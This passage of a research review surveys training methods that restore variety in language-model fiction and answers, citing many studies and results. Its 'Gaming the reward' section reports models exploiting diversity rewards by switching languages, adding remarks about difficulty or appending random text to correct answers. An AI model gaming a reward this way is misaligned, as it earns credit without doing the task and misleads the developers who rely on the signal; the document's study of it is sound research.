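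They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on that dataset, HH-RLHF, and compared the result with DPO at various temperatures. For a similar gain in variety, their method, Soft Preference Learning, lost less quality. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories about Dr. Amelia broke down into fragments of code. At a ratio of 2, Soft Preference Learning produced stories about a Dr. Alanna with a sick mother and a Dr. Emma Hughes with an unconscious sister. Both stories still put a worried doctor in a hospital with a seriously ill relative, much like DPO's stories.

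Another option is to replace the usual KL divergence with a different measure. The usual version averages over the trained model's answers, so the penalty is small when the model stops giving an answer. Suppose the reference model writes two plots equally often. The penalty for dropping one is at most log 2, or 0.69. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, and its penalty grows without limit as the dropped plot disappears. When that plot's share falls to 1%, the usual penalty is 0.64 and the forward penalty is 1.61.

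The protection also covers the reference model's bad answers. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared several such measures within DPO. The usual KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but lowered accuracy.

### Stories that still follow the same pattern

All these methods measure variety by words, embeddings or probabilities, but stories can differ on all three and still feel alike. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined two other features of stories, their emotional arc and their type of opening. Both became less varied even in models trained with diversity-preserving methods. For example, a model could write about a bear prince, a bear astronaut and a bear on trial, but open every story with the weather and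 end it with a reconciliation.

The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies unintended signals in the preference data. A small bias would be enough. If raters chose a happy ending over an equally well-written sad one 55% of the time, and the reference model wrote both equally often, the ideal solution at β = 0.1 would produce happy endings 88% of the time. Choosing pairs by embedding distance wouldn't prevent this if the distance depended mostly on the story's topic. ReDiPO might make the problem worse, because the assistant keeps the base model's topic but retells the story in its own way.

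The paper covers only two features, and some convergence could reflect competent storytelling. Even so, convergence is the most serious problem for this family of methods, because readers may well notice a repeated ending more than a new setting.

A better preference signal would have to cover sets of stories as well as single ones, because a rater has to read several bear stories together to notice that they all end the same way. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) partly does this by comparing groups of answers. Llama 3 8B wrote better fiction after this training than after training on the usual comparisons of single answers. To encourage variety, the raters or measures that compare the groups would also have to consider how the stories are told.

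The signal would also have to separate quality from habitual choices, such as a story's arc, opening and ending. Developers could label these features and pair stories that share them, so that a well-written sad story is compared with a badly written sad one. If readers are evenly split between happy and sad endings, the training data should record the split instead of marking one ending as preferred. But developers can only match features that someone has already noticed, so people would still need to read whole sets of stories to find the next repeated pattern.

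## Rewarding variety in reinforcement learning

DPO usually learns from pairs that a developer prepares in advance. A bear story that was rare when the pairs were prepared keeps its advantage even if the model later starts writing bear stories constantly. Reinforcement learning can correct for this, because the model writes a new batch of answers to each prompt throughout training. Once a batch is complete, a program can give a story a lower reward if several others share its plot. When the plot becomes rare again, its reward recovers.

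### Multiplying quality by rarity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built this idea into GRPO and called the result DARLING. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and a reward model scores their quality. A classifier trained on human labels from NoveltyBench compares the answers, and the program groups those with the same meaning. The reward is then

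reward = quality × (8 − size of the answer's group) / 7

The fraction is the share of the other seven answers that differ from this one. In the invented batch below, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the batch average.

| Story | Copies | Quality | Rarity | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear looks for honey | 4 | 0.9 | 4/7 | 0.51 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
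| Bear befriends a seal | 2 | 0.8 | 6/7 | 0.69 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| Bear stands trial | 1 | 0.7 | 7/7 | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Garbled text | 1 | 0.1 | 7/7 | 0.10 | −0.65 | −0.43 |

If the reward measured only quality, training would make the honey story more common and the trial story rarer. DARLING does the opposite, but it still gives the garbled text a lower reward, even though that text is unique.

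If all eight stories had the same plot, every rarity would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the batch. DARLING therefore can't bring back a plot that the model has stopped writing. Multiplying quality by rarity also makes the result depend on where the quality scale starts. Adding 1 to every quality score wouldn't change how a reward model ranks the stories, but in this batch it would give the garbled text a higher reward (1.10) than each honey story (1.09).

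Li and colleagues also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. When eight answers have nearly equal scores, the differences are mostly noise, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies them.

They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user requests. The table shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers.

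| Training | Distinct, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

For the smaller model, DARLING mainly prevented the loss of variety that ordinary GRPO caused. For the larger one, it also added variety. The classifier accounted for only part of the gain. When the researchers added the rarity term but kept the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. When they removed the division without adding the rarity term, it gave 2.28, so the two changes worked much better together.

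In one example, training with DARLING made a model's answers more varied but may also have made them wordier. A user asked for the name of one website for buying a leather wallet, without the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but added a long justification each time.

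DARLING also helped in competition mathematics, where a program checks the answers. On a single try, two Qwen models trained with DARLING solved 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points more of the problems than the same models trained with GRPO. With 128 tries per problem, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points, as one would expect if the models had learned more ways to approach a problem.

In a later, less favourable test, Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DARLING, and the number of distinct answers out of 64 rose only from 18.1 to 20.5. Quality improved, so the reward seems to have favoured quality over variety in this case.

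### Evening out the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues, who blame the usual objective for collapse, designed a method that needs no measure of variety. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) aims to make every answer above a quality threshold, τ, equally likely. It adds two steps to ordinary training:

1. Among the answers in a batch that score at least τ, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
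2. Replace the reward of every answer y that scores at least τ with R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The new reward works because, in the ideal solution given earlier, an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(reward/β). For good answers, the new reward cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) × e^(R(z)/β), so they are all equally likely.

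The change to the rewards can be tiny. If the reference model writes one plot 15 times as often as another, the rarer one needs a bonus of β × log 15 to become equally likely, which is 0.0027 at β = 0.001. MARA also makes an excellent story and an acceptable one equally likely if both are above the quality threshold.

MARA's weakness for stories is that it evens out the probabilities of texts rather than plots. A plot that the model can write in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of a plot it can write in only one. Longer texts also get larger bonuses because they have lower probabilities. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by 0.5, 100 extra tokens add 0.05 to a story's bonus at β = 0.001 and 5 at β = 0.1.

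In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, while many MARA runs ended close to an even split.

The results on open-ended requests were weaker. Qwen3 1.7B gave 4.01 distinct answers on NoveltyBench before training and 3.96 after GRPO. With MARA it gave 4.14 using the usual KL penalty and 4.62 using forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, and only the forward KL gain exceeded that. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 and 0.193 in the two MARA versions, no better than GRPO's 0.193. Both MARA versions scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training.

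### Making probability proportional to reward

Sinha and colleagues set out to break the feedback loop described earlier, in which a common answer grows faster because it turns up in more batches. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides an answer's reward by its share of the batch:

scaled reward = r / max(share, ε)

In the batch of bear stories, the honey story would get a reward of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the trial story 0.7/0.125 = 5.6. The small number ε limits the reward a rare answer can get. At ε = 0.2, the trial story would get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

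Without a KL penalty, training of this kind can settle where each answer's probability equals its reward divided by the sum of all rewards. For the four kinds of text in the batch, that gives 36%, 32%, 28% and 4%. This works well if wrong answers earn exactly zero. But in fiction, a reward model might give a hundred kinds of garbled text 0.1 each, and the three good plots would then make up only 19% of the output.

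The method also has to count repeated answers. Eight bear stories worded differently are eight different texts, so a developer would need something like DARLING's classifier to identify the repeats. Sinha and colleagues tested tasks where this problem doesn't arise, such as those in HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence and a program can list every valid answer. Their model found 44% of the valid causal graphs, 90% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 61% of the valid logical rules, compared with 16%, 32% and 9.5% for a model trained with GRPO.

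These are large gains on a task that resembles part of scientific work, but they depend heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, the share found ranged from 18% to 44% as the researchers changed the batch size and ε, with no clear pattern. The headline figure comes from the best combination.

Flow-based training has the same target. Generative flow networks treat writing an answer as a branching flow. The flow into each unfinished answer must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished answer must match its reward. FlowRL (2025) adapts this idea to language models. According to Sinha and colleagues, these methods usually need extra parts, such as a learned normalizing constant. In their HypoSpace tests, FlowRL did slightly worse than GRPO on two tasks and slightly better on one, but they were comparing it with their own method.

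The Olmo 3 results gave only mixed support to the idea that RLVR narrows a model's correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using problems with several correct solutions that a program can tell apart. Training reduced the variety among Qwen2.5 3B's correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. Finished commercial models also showed little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at each graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

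Their remedy, Re:Max, stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally, however often each one appeared, instead of rewarding rarity. Both accuracy and variety improved at three model sizes. As with inverse probability scaling, using Re:Max for stories would require a reliable way to decide when two answers are the same.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to get variety without a diversity score. The method replaces the single reward with a range of possible reward functions and scores a set of answers together. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a funny bear story or a sad one. Two funny stories have a 50% chance of missing what the user wants, while one of each covers both cases.

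### Creative priming

Albalak and colleagues think training on good answers is the wrong way to teach creativity. Reinforcement learning makes a successful story more likely to appear again, and each repetition makes it less new. They call this the creative paradox. To avoid it, they reward the advice that led to a story instead of the story itself.

Creative priming uses two models. One reads the request and writes a primer, which is a few sentences on how to approach the task. The other uses the request and the primer to write the answer. Training changes only the first model, so no story becomes more likely because it earned a high reward. For a story about a girl and her dog, one primer suggested focusing on an unusual skill the dog has, which could lead to many different stories.

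During training, the primer model writes eight primers for each request, and the frozen model writes eight answers to each primer. GRPO then compares the primers. A primer's reward is the product of six terms, each between 0 and 1:

- The creativity of its answers. For each answer, this is its mean distance from eight ordinary answers by the untrained model, multiplied by a quality score.
- The mean distance between its eight answers.
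- The mean distance between its answers and those from the other seven primers.
- A language model's rating of the primer, for example for being specific and faithful to the request.
- The primer's distance from the other primers for the same request.
- The primer's distance from primers for other requests, which discourages advice that would fit anything.

A reward model scores quality based on the original request without the primer, so an answer that follows the advice but ignores the user's request gets a low score.

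Both models in the main test were Qwen3 8B. The researchers collected 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts, using a new primer for each answer. An answer counted as good if it matched or beat the untrained model's average quality on that prompt, and as new if its embedding distance from each of the untrained model's 64 answers was at least 0.2. The last column gives the number of distinct answers that were both good and new.

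| Method | Distinct answers | Quality (out of 100) | New, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B alone | 18.1 | 90.5 | – |
| Untrained primer | 20.0 | 91.7 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 33.4 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 28.1 | 88.4 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 45.3 | 85.7 | 22.8 |

Diversified GRPO multiplies an answer's quality by its mean embedding distance from the other answers in its batch. All three trained methods in the table also included a reward for distance from the untrained model's answers. Without that reward, the last column would read 6.0 for Diversified GRPO, 1.8 for DARLING and 16.1 for creative priming.

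The figure of 7.6 overstates creative priming's lead because Diversified GRPO used batches of eight. With batches of 32, its count rose to 15.3. Creative priming produced about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many such answers as the best versions of its rivals.

The trained primer also worked with commercial models it had not been trained with. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers out of 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and with GPT-5.4 from 5.5 to 32.3. Quality rose by four to five points in both cases. A developer can therefore train a small open model and use it to vary the output of a large one without access to the large model's weights. The method requires generating one primer per answer, and it does not expand what the large model is capable of writing.

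Part of that gain comes from sending 64 different prompts instead of the same prompt 64 times. Verbalized sampling, which needs no training, is a tougher comparison. It gave 23.9 distinct answers with Sonnet 4.6 and 24.5 with Opus 4.8, where the primer gave 18.4. But fewer of its answers were both new and good. With Sonnet, 10.1 distinct answers passed both tests, compared with 16.8 for the primer and 32.3 for the two methods combined.

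### Does priming escape the paradox?

The paradox is a stronger objection to a fixed reward than to one that depends on the other answers in the batch. DARLING's reward for a plot falls as the plot becomes common, so a plot that succeeds early won't necessarily take over. A reward for distance from a frozen set of old answers doesn't fall in this way, so a model can move to a new group of answers, all far from the old ones, and keep earning the reward while it repeats them.

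As Diversified GRPO's batch size rose from 8 to 64, the distance between its answers and the untrained model's grew from 25.6 to 33.5 on a scale of 100, while the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5. This supports Albalak and colleagues' claim that more reinforcement of the same kind eventually backfires.

The same argument should apply to the primer. GRPO makes successful primers more likely, so advice that worked once becomes more common. The two terms for variety among primers work against this tendency but don't remove it. In one experiment, the judge only deducted points for faults, and there was no reward for distance from ordinary answers. The primer model settled on safe advice, and the number of new, good and distinct answers fell from 16.1 to 10.4.

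Even in the main version, the primers show signs of repetition. Of nine examples printed in the paper, six begin with "Focus on", and several call for something specific or concrete. A shared opening doesn't matter much if the advice differs, and 64 primers did lead to about 45 distinct answers. But stories written for different requests might all come to depend on one odd, concrete detail. Researchers could check for this by counting distinct primers at successive checkpoints and comparing stories across requests.

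Creative priming's results also rely on embedding distance as a sign of novelty. Training and testing used different embedding models, which makes it harder for the primer to exploit one model's quirks. But an answer can still score as distant without being more creative. The highest-scoring primed answer to "Tell me a dad joke" was about someone who used a brush to paint a wall and painted only their own face. It is very different from the usual scarecrow joke, but not obviously funnier.

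The cut-off of 0.2 is questionable too. It comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas can be closer than that. How often this happens may depend on the embedding model, but the test probably discards some new ideas.

Changes of style can also increase the distance. Answers by Qwen3 8B averaged 261 tokens before training, 23 after Diversified GRPO and 410 after DARLING, which also doubled the use of lists. Creative priming changed the use of common words such as "the" and "of" least, so more of its distance probably came from content. But its average sentence length rose from 13 words to 21.

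### Rewarding choices of genre, tone and names

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) defines variety by choices that a reader would recognize. Its method, DivLM, compares ten stories for the same prompt by genre, tone, style and the names they use. A language model assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action or dialogue). The model's labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other.

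A story gets a higher reward when the number of stories in its category is close to an even share of the batch. Ten stories can't divide evenly among three tones, so the ideal split is 4, 3 and 3. If eight of the ten are humorous, that is four more than the nearest ideal count. The largest possible excess is six, so each humorous story gets a tone score of 1 − 4/6, or 0.33.

Names are scored differently because there is no fixed list of them. If a story's only named character is Elias, and five of the other nine stories also have an Elias, its name score is (1 − 5/9)^5, or about 0.02. This reward directly discourages reusing the lighthouse keeper's name that Hamilton and Mimno kept finding.

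Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train the base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction. They then restore its ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference between the assistant's weights and the original base model's. Llama 3.1 8B started with an average diversity reward of 0.38. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 0.45, while the full method, which includes this preparation, raised it to 0.71.

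Since the method trains on this reward, the human evaluation is more informative. For 30 prompts, three people rated each set of five stories on a scale of 1 to 5. The table compares DivLM with Diversity Quality Optimization, another method that rewards distance between answers, and with Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO.

| Method | Embedding distance | Diversity, human rating | Quality, human rating |
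|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Diversity Quality Optimization | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |

Weighted DPO's stories were the most varied by embedding distance. Readers didn't find them the most varied, perhaps because the stories were so badly written in this test, where only 2% reached an ending. Their poor quality also makes this a poor test of Chung and colleagues' method, which did much better in their own experiments. The readers didn't rate the original Llama model's stories, so the ratings can't show how much DivLM improved on it.

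Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained a version that used embedding distance as its diversity reward. It reached a distance of 0.230, about the same as DivLM's, but hardly changed the range of tones and slightly narrowed the range of styles. A model can therefore earn a high reward for distance without varying its tone or style more than before, which is strong evidence against using embedding distance as the only measure of variety in fiction.

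Their own definition also has gaps. A comic prompt doesn't necessarily call for three or four sombre stories, and the reward doesn't cover plots or endings, so all ten stories could still end the same way.

### Gaming the reward

A model can exploit any measure of variety. When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of unusual four-token sequences, the model often earned the reward on mathematics problems by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

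*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a similar problem with school arithmetic. The model gave the correct answer, which earned the correctness reward, and then added random text to make its answers differ. When the researchers reduced the diversity reward for text unrelated to the question, the model switched to random text that was superficially related. The problem didn't occur when a reward model judged the whole answer.

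Models have an especially strong incentive to pursue a diversity reward on hard problems, where a different answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the reward and gives it only for correct answers. For open-ended requests, *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a minimum quality for each prompt and gives no reward for variety below it. Weak answers still earn some reward for improving, and the method penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. DivLM uses a similar threshold and limits how much a story can gain by listing extra names.

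These safeguards make the methods depend more on the quality score. DARLING, creative priming and MARA's test on open-ended requests all get that score from a preference-trained reward model, so they add to preference training more than they replace it. If the reward model undervalues strange stories, DARLING multiplies their rarity by a low number, and they may fall below MARA's threshold. DivLM is less affected because its quality score mainly measures whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary from the model. An odd story can meet all three criteria even if most raters would have chosen a more familiar one.

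## Supervised training on many valid answers

Unlike DARLING or creative priming, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no quality score. If the training data contain fifty good bear stories, the model learns from all fifty, including the ones a reward model would have ranked last. But SFT also caused some of the largest losses of variety in open models. Whether it increases or reduces variety depends mainly on the answers in the training data.

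### Why imitation can preserve variety

Suppose that people asked for a bear story write about honey 50% of the time, a seal 30% and a trial 20%. Let p be these shares and q the model's probabilities. SFT minimizes the average of −log q over the examples, which equals

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of the human stories, so the loss is lowest when q matches p exactly, which gives 1.03 here. A model that generated the honey story 90% of the time and the others 5% each would have a loss of 1.55. Maximizing reward alone would produce a model that generates only the highest-scoring story.

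Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a guarantee about variety. They use the collision probability, C, which is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. For the human bear stories it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and for the repetitive model it is about 0.82. They prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

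If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for long texts, because the divergence for a whole story is the sum over its tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, and the bound then allows any difference between the two probabilities.

The same reasoning explains why SFT narrows a model's answers when one or two other models wrote the examples. Here p is the teachers' range of answers, so a student that learns it perfectly will be as repetitive as they are. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think route, which trained on answers from two teachers, ended up with 78% less semantic diversity than the base model on conversations about contested topics.

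Springer and colleagues tested directly how the variety of topics in training data affects a model's stories. They built training sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories each, labelled by topic, that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider variety of topics. Since the sets were the same size, this is strong evidence that a developer can't fix narrow data by adding more stories on the same topics.

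### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues also compared a model's variety with people's. Their collision ratio, R, is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. At R = 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do. If R is below 1, the model is more varied than people are.

They fine-tuned four small assistants, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on too few examples could move a model further from the human level. The smaller Qwen model started closest to that level, but its ratio rose as high as 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

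The other test with human data used programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Two programs are almost never identical, so the researchers compared their structure. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on human programs moved all four closer to the human level of 1.

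Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from incorrect programs, because the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python, while the human programs had all been accepted as correct solutions.

Too much variety is possible in theory as well. Averaged over repeated training runs,

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

Variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another, and bias is the gap between their average and the human distribution. Variance and squared bias are never negative, so they can only reduce variety. Alignment is negative when the model's errors shift probability from common answers to rare ones. If 80% of people tell the honey story and 20% the trial story, a model that splits evenly between them has a squared bias of 0.18, an alignment of −0.36, and a ratio of 0.74, which means it is too varied.

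These results fit Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that more SFT examples reduced variety. In both cases, more data brought the variety of the model's output closer to that of its training examples.

The method needs thousands of human answers to the kind of request the model will receive. For fiction, 3,000 may be far too few, because a story prompt has many more possible answers than a survey question, which has only a handful. A correct ratio also doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model that told the trial story 80% of the time and the honey story 20% would have a ratio of 1. Human answers contain errors and prejudices, so a developer should compare the model's accuracy and refusals before and after training.

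### Many answers to one description

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train a model on tasks that each have a range of valid answers. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey responses, individual people's preferences, poems, baby names and cards drawn from a shuffled deck. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by many answers in random order.

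A sequence might begin with "names for a bear in a children's story" and continue with Marmalade, Bruno and a dozen others. Only the names count towards the loss. When the model predicts the first name, it has only the description to use, so its best strategy is to spread its probability over every suitable name. By the fifth name, it can also use the first four, and it should favour Finnish names if those are all Finnish. In 20% of cases, the program leaves out the description, and the model has to infer the task from the examples. Training makes a single pass through the data, because repeated passes could make the model memorize particular answers.

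The researchers trained three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, then tested them on 22 tasks where a program could check the answers. The table shows how many of 100 attempts were both valid and different from each other, averaged over the three model families.

| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
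| Usual assistant | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

The method's main benefit is removing the need for examples. Someone who can write three good examples gets nearly as many distinct answers from an ordinary base model. The count of distinct answers also includes those that differ only in wording, which is reasonable for names but too generous for stories.

When the researchers counted the loss on only the first answer in each sequence, the model did just as well from a description alone (37.9) but worse from examples alone (33.0). So the long sequences mostly teach the model to learn from examples, while the variety comes from the data. A model trained on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, in the same format, produced only 12.7 distinct valid answers from a description, compared with 21.8 for a model trained on an equally small sample of the varied tasks.

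Sorensen and colleagues also measured steerability, or how well a model adjusts to new information in its prompt. One task was predicting a person's next answer from their earlier ones. Assistants with ordinary post-training were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the Spectrum-tuned models assigned better probabilities than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they were more accurate in only 3 and less accurate in 2, so the method mostly avoids the damage from ordinary post-training and adds little new ability.

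This training also produces a weaker assistant. Judged by human annotators, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model gave more distinct valid answers to NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts than either the base model or the usual assistant. On requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it did no better than the base model, partly because it often ignored instructions such as "In five words". Answers of the wrong length are therefore an early sign that the model is ignoring instructions.

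Safety is a bigger problem because these models try to carry out any description, just as a base model would. A developer would have to add examples of refusals or filter requests with another model, and then check that the outputs were still varied.

### Choosing a topic before writing

Springer and colleagues' method of training on short notes aims to keep the base model's range of topics while teaching it to behave like an assistant. The method has to begin in pretraining, when a language model tags each passage of the training text with details such as its topic, location, action and the people it mentions. The tags go before the passage, and the new model learns to predict both, so it learns which topics could plausibly come next in a text as well as how to write about them.

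During supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a request, tags for the answer, and the answer. The loss excludes the tags, except in 0.3% of examples, where it includes the tag names to keep the format stable. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, perhaps "topic: treasure" and "location: Baghdad", and then writes a story that fits them. The program removes the tags before the user sees the answer.

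The researchers built models of three sizes and repeated their "Once upon a time" test. The table gives the average entropy of the stories' labelled features, which is higher when the stories vary more.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

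The paper's headline claim of six times less collapse comes from the largest model. The gain is substantial at the other sizes but doesn't rise steadily with size. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

Both parts of the method improve the score. Without tags in pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, less than half of the full method's improvement over ordinary SFT. When the largest model wrote the story without writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01.

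Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Developers could reuse the tags for bigger models, but anyone starting from an existing base model can't get the full benefit.

The training did little harm to general abilities. Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary SFT, and the largest model solved 36.4% of school arithmetic problems, compared with 35.4% for ordinary SFT. Problems are more likely to show in the stories. In one of the paper's examples, the tags name Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, but the story opens in "a quiet corner of the world" and introduces a woman named Amira, followed by the line "their names were Mir Hussein and Abbey". Comparing tags with finished stories would show how often the two don't match.

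The tags may also pose a safety risk, because they preserve the base model's choice of topics. A child who asks for a bear story could in principle get one on a violent topic that ordinary SFT would have made rare. Since the tags are plain text, a filter could reject such topics before the model writes the story.

### Learning when to write like a base model

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) starts from a finished assistant, so it needs much less training. It uses Yichen Wang and colleagues' method, described earlier, in which a base model and an assistant write each answer together and the base model supplies the less predictable words. The researchers collected three such answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts, put markers around the passages from the base model, and fine-tuned the assistant on the marked text. The trained model writes the whole answer alone,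 inserting the markers itself where it switches to freer writing.

The table gives results for stories by Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Version | Embedding distance | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.309 | 3.99 | 3.69 |
| Base model and assistant together | 0.255 | 3.41 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned without markers | 0.444 | 3.42 | 3.43 |
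| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

Most of the gain in variety came without the markers. The markers seem to help quality more than variety, though how much they help depends on the model. For Qwen2.5 7B, relevance was 3.84 with markers and 2.76 without.

It is harder to explain why the fine-tuned model's output was so much more varied than that of the pair of models it imitated. Sahu and colleagues think the model learned a more general skill from the examples. But in this test the pair's output was less varied than the assistant's alone, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had reported, so the comparison may understate how varied the pair's output can be.

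The paper's scores suggest that quality suffers, despite its claim to the contrary. Relevance and coherence fell in all five models tested, with relevance down by 0.3 to 0.8 points. However, a reward model for writing quality scored CreativeInstruct higher than the original assistant in four of the five. The most likely failure is therefore a well-written story that strays from the request, and checking whether each story includes everything the user asked for would catch it. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B this way raised its accuracy on one math test from 37.4% to 42.4% and left another almost unchanged.

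CreativeInstruct's stories repeated each other less than the original Llama assistant's. When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original assistant began three stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence", while CreativeInstruct's three began differently. Across all prompts, the share of names that were unique within a prompt's stories rose from 18% to 37%. Three annotators compared sets of five short stories and found CreativeInstruct's more creative 70.3% of the time. They found them more diverse only 57.4% of the time, which could be due to chance. They disagreed so much about quality that the researchers left those ratings out.

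### Fine-tuning on one author's books

A model can also learn from a single writer, which makes its voice less varied but unlike the usual assistant's. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Each copy then learned to turn a description back into the author's prose.

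For comparison, 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, imitated the same authors. These writers also judged the excerpts as experts, though never their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. None of the judges knew which excerpts came from a model.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the style. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases. General readers had already favoured the prompted models on quality, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. The table shows the estimated chance that a reader chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt.

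| Readers | Better writing | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 70% | 80% |

General readers mostly gave flow and clarity as their reasons, and often chose the excerpt that was easier to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and they agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. A reward model fitted to general readers' choices would therefore have done little to discourage the prompted models' style, even though experts disliked it.

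Fine-tuning removed much of that style. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. After fine-tuning, clichés also no longer explained a significant part of the link between sounding like AI and losing the comparison. This is strong evidence that an assistant's familiar style comes from its training and isn't a fixed limit of language models.

The study is much weaker evidence about original ideas. The prompts specified what should happen in each excerpt, so neither the models nor the human writers invented the plots. The human writers were also imitating another author's style, which may not have brought out their best work. Thirty fine-tuned models could supply thirty voices because each learned from a different one. But each model contributed only one excerpt to the comparison, so the study can't show whether ten stories from the same model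 would differ.

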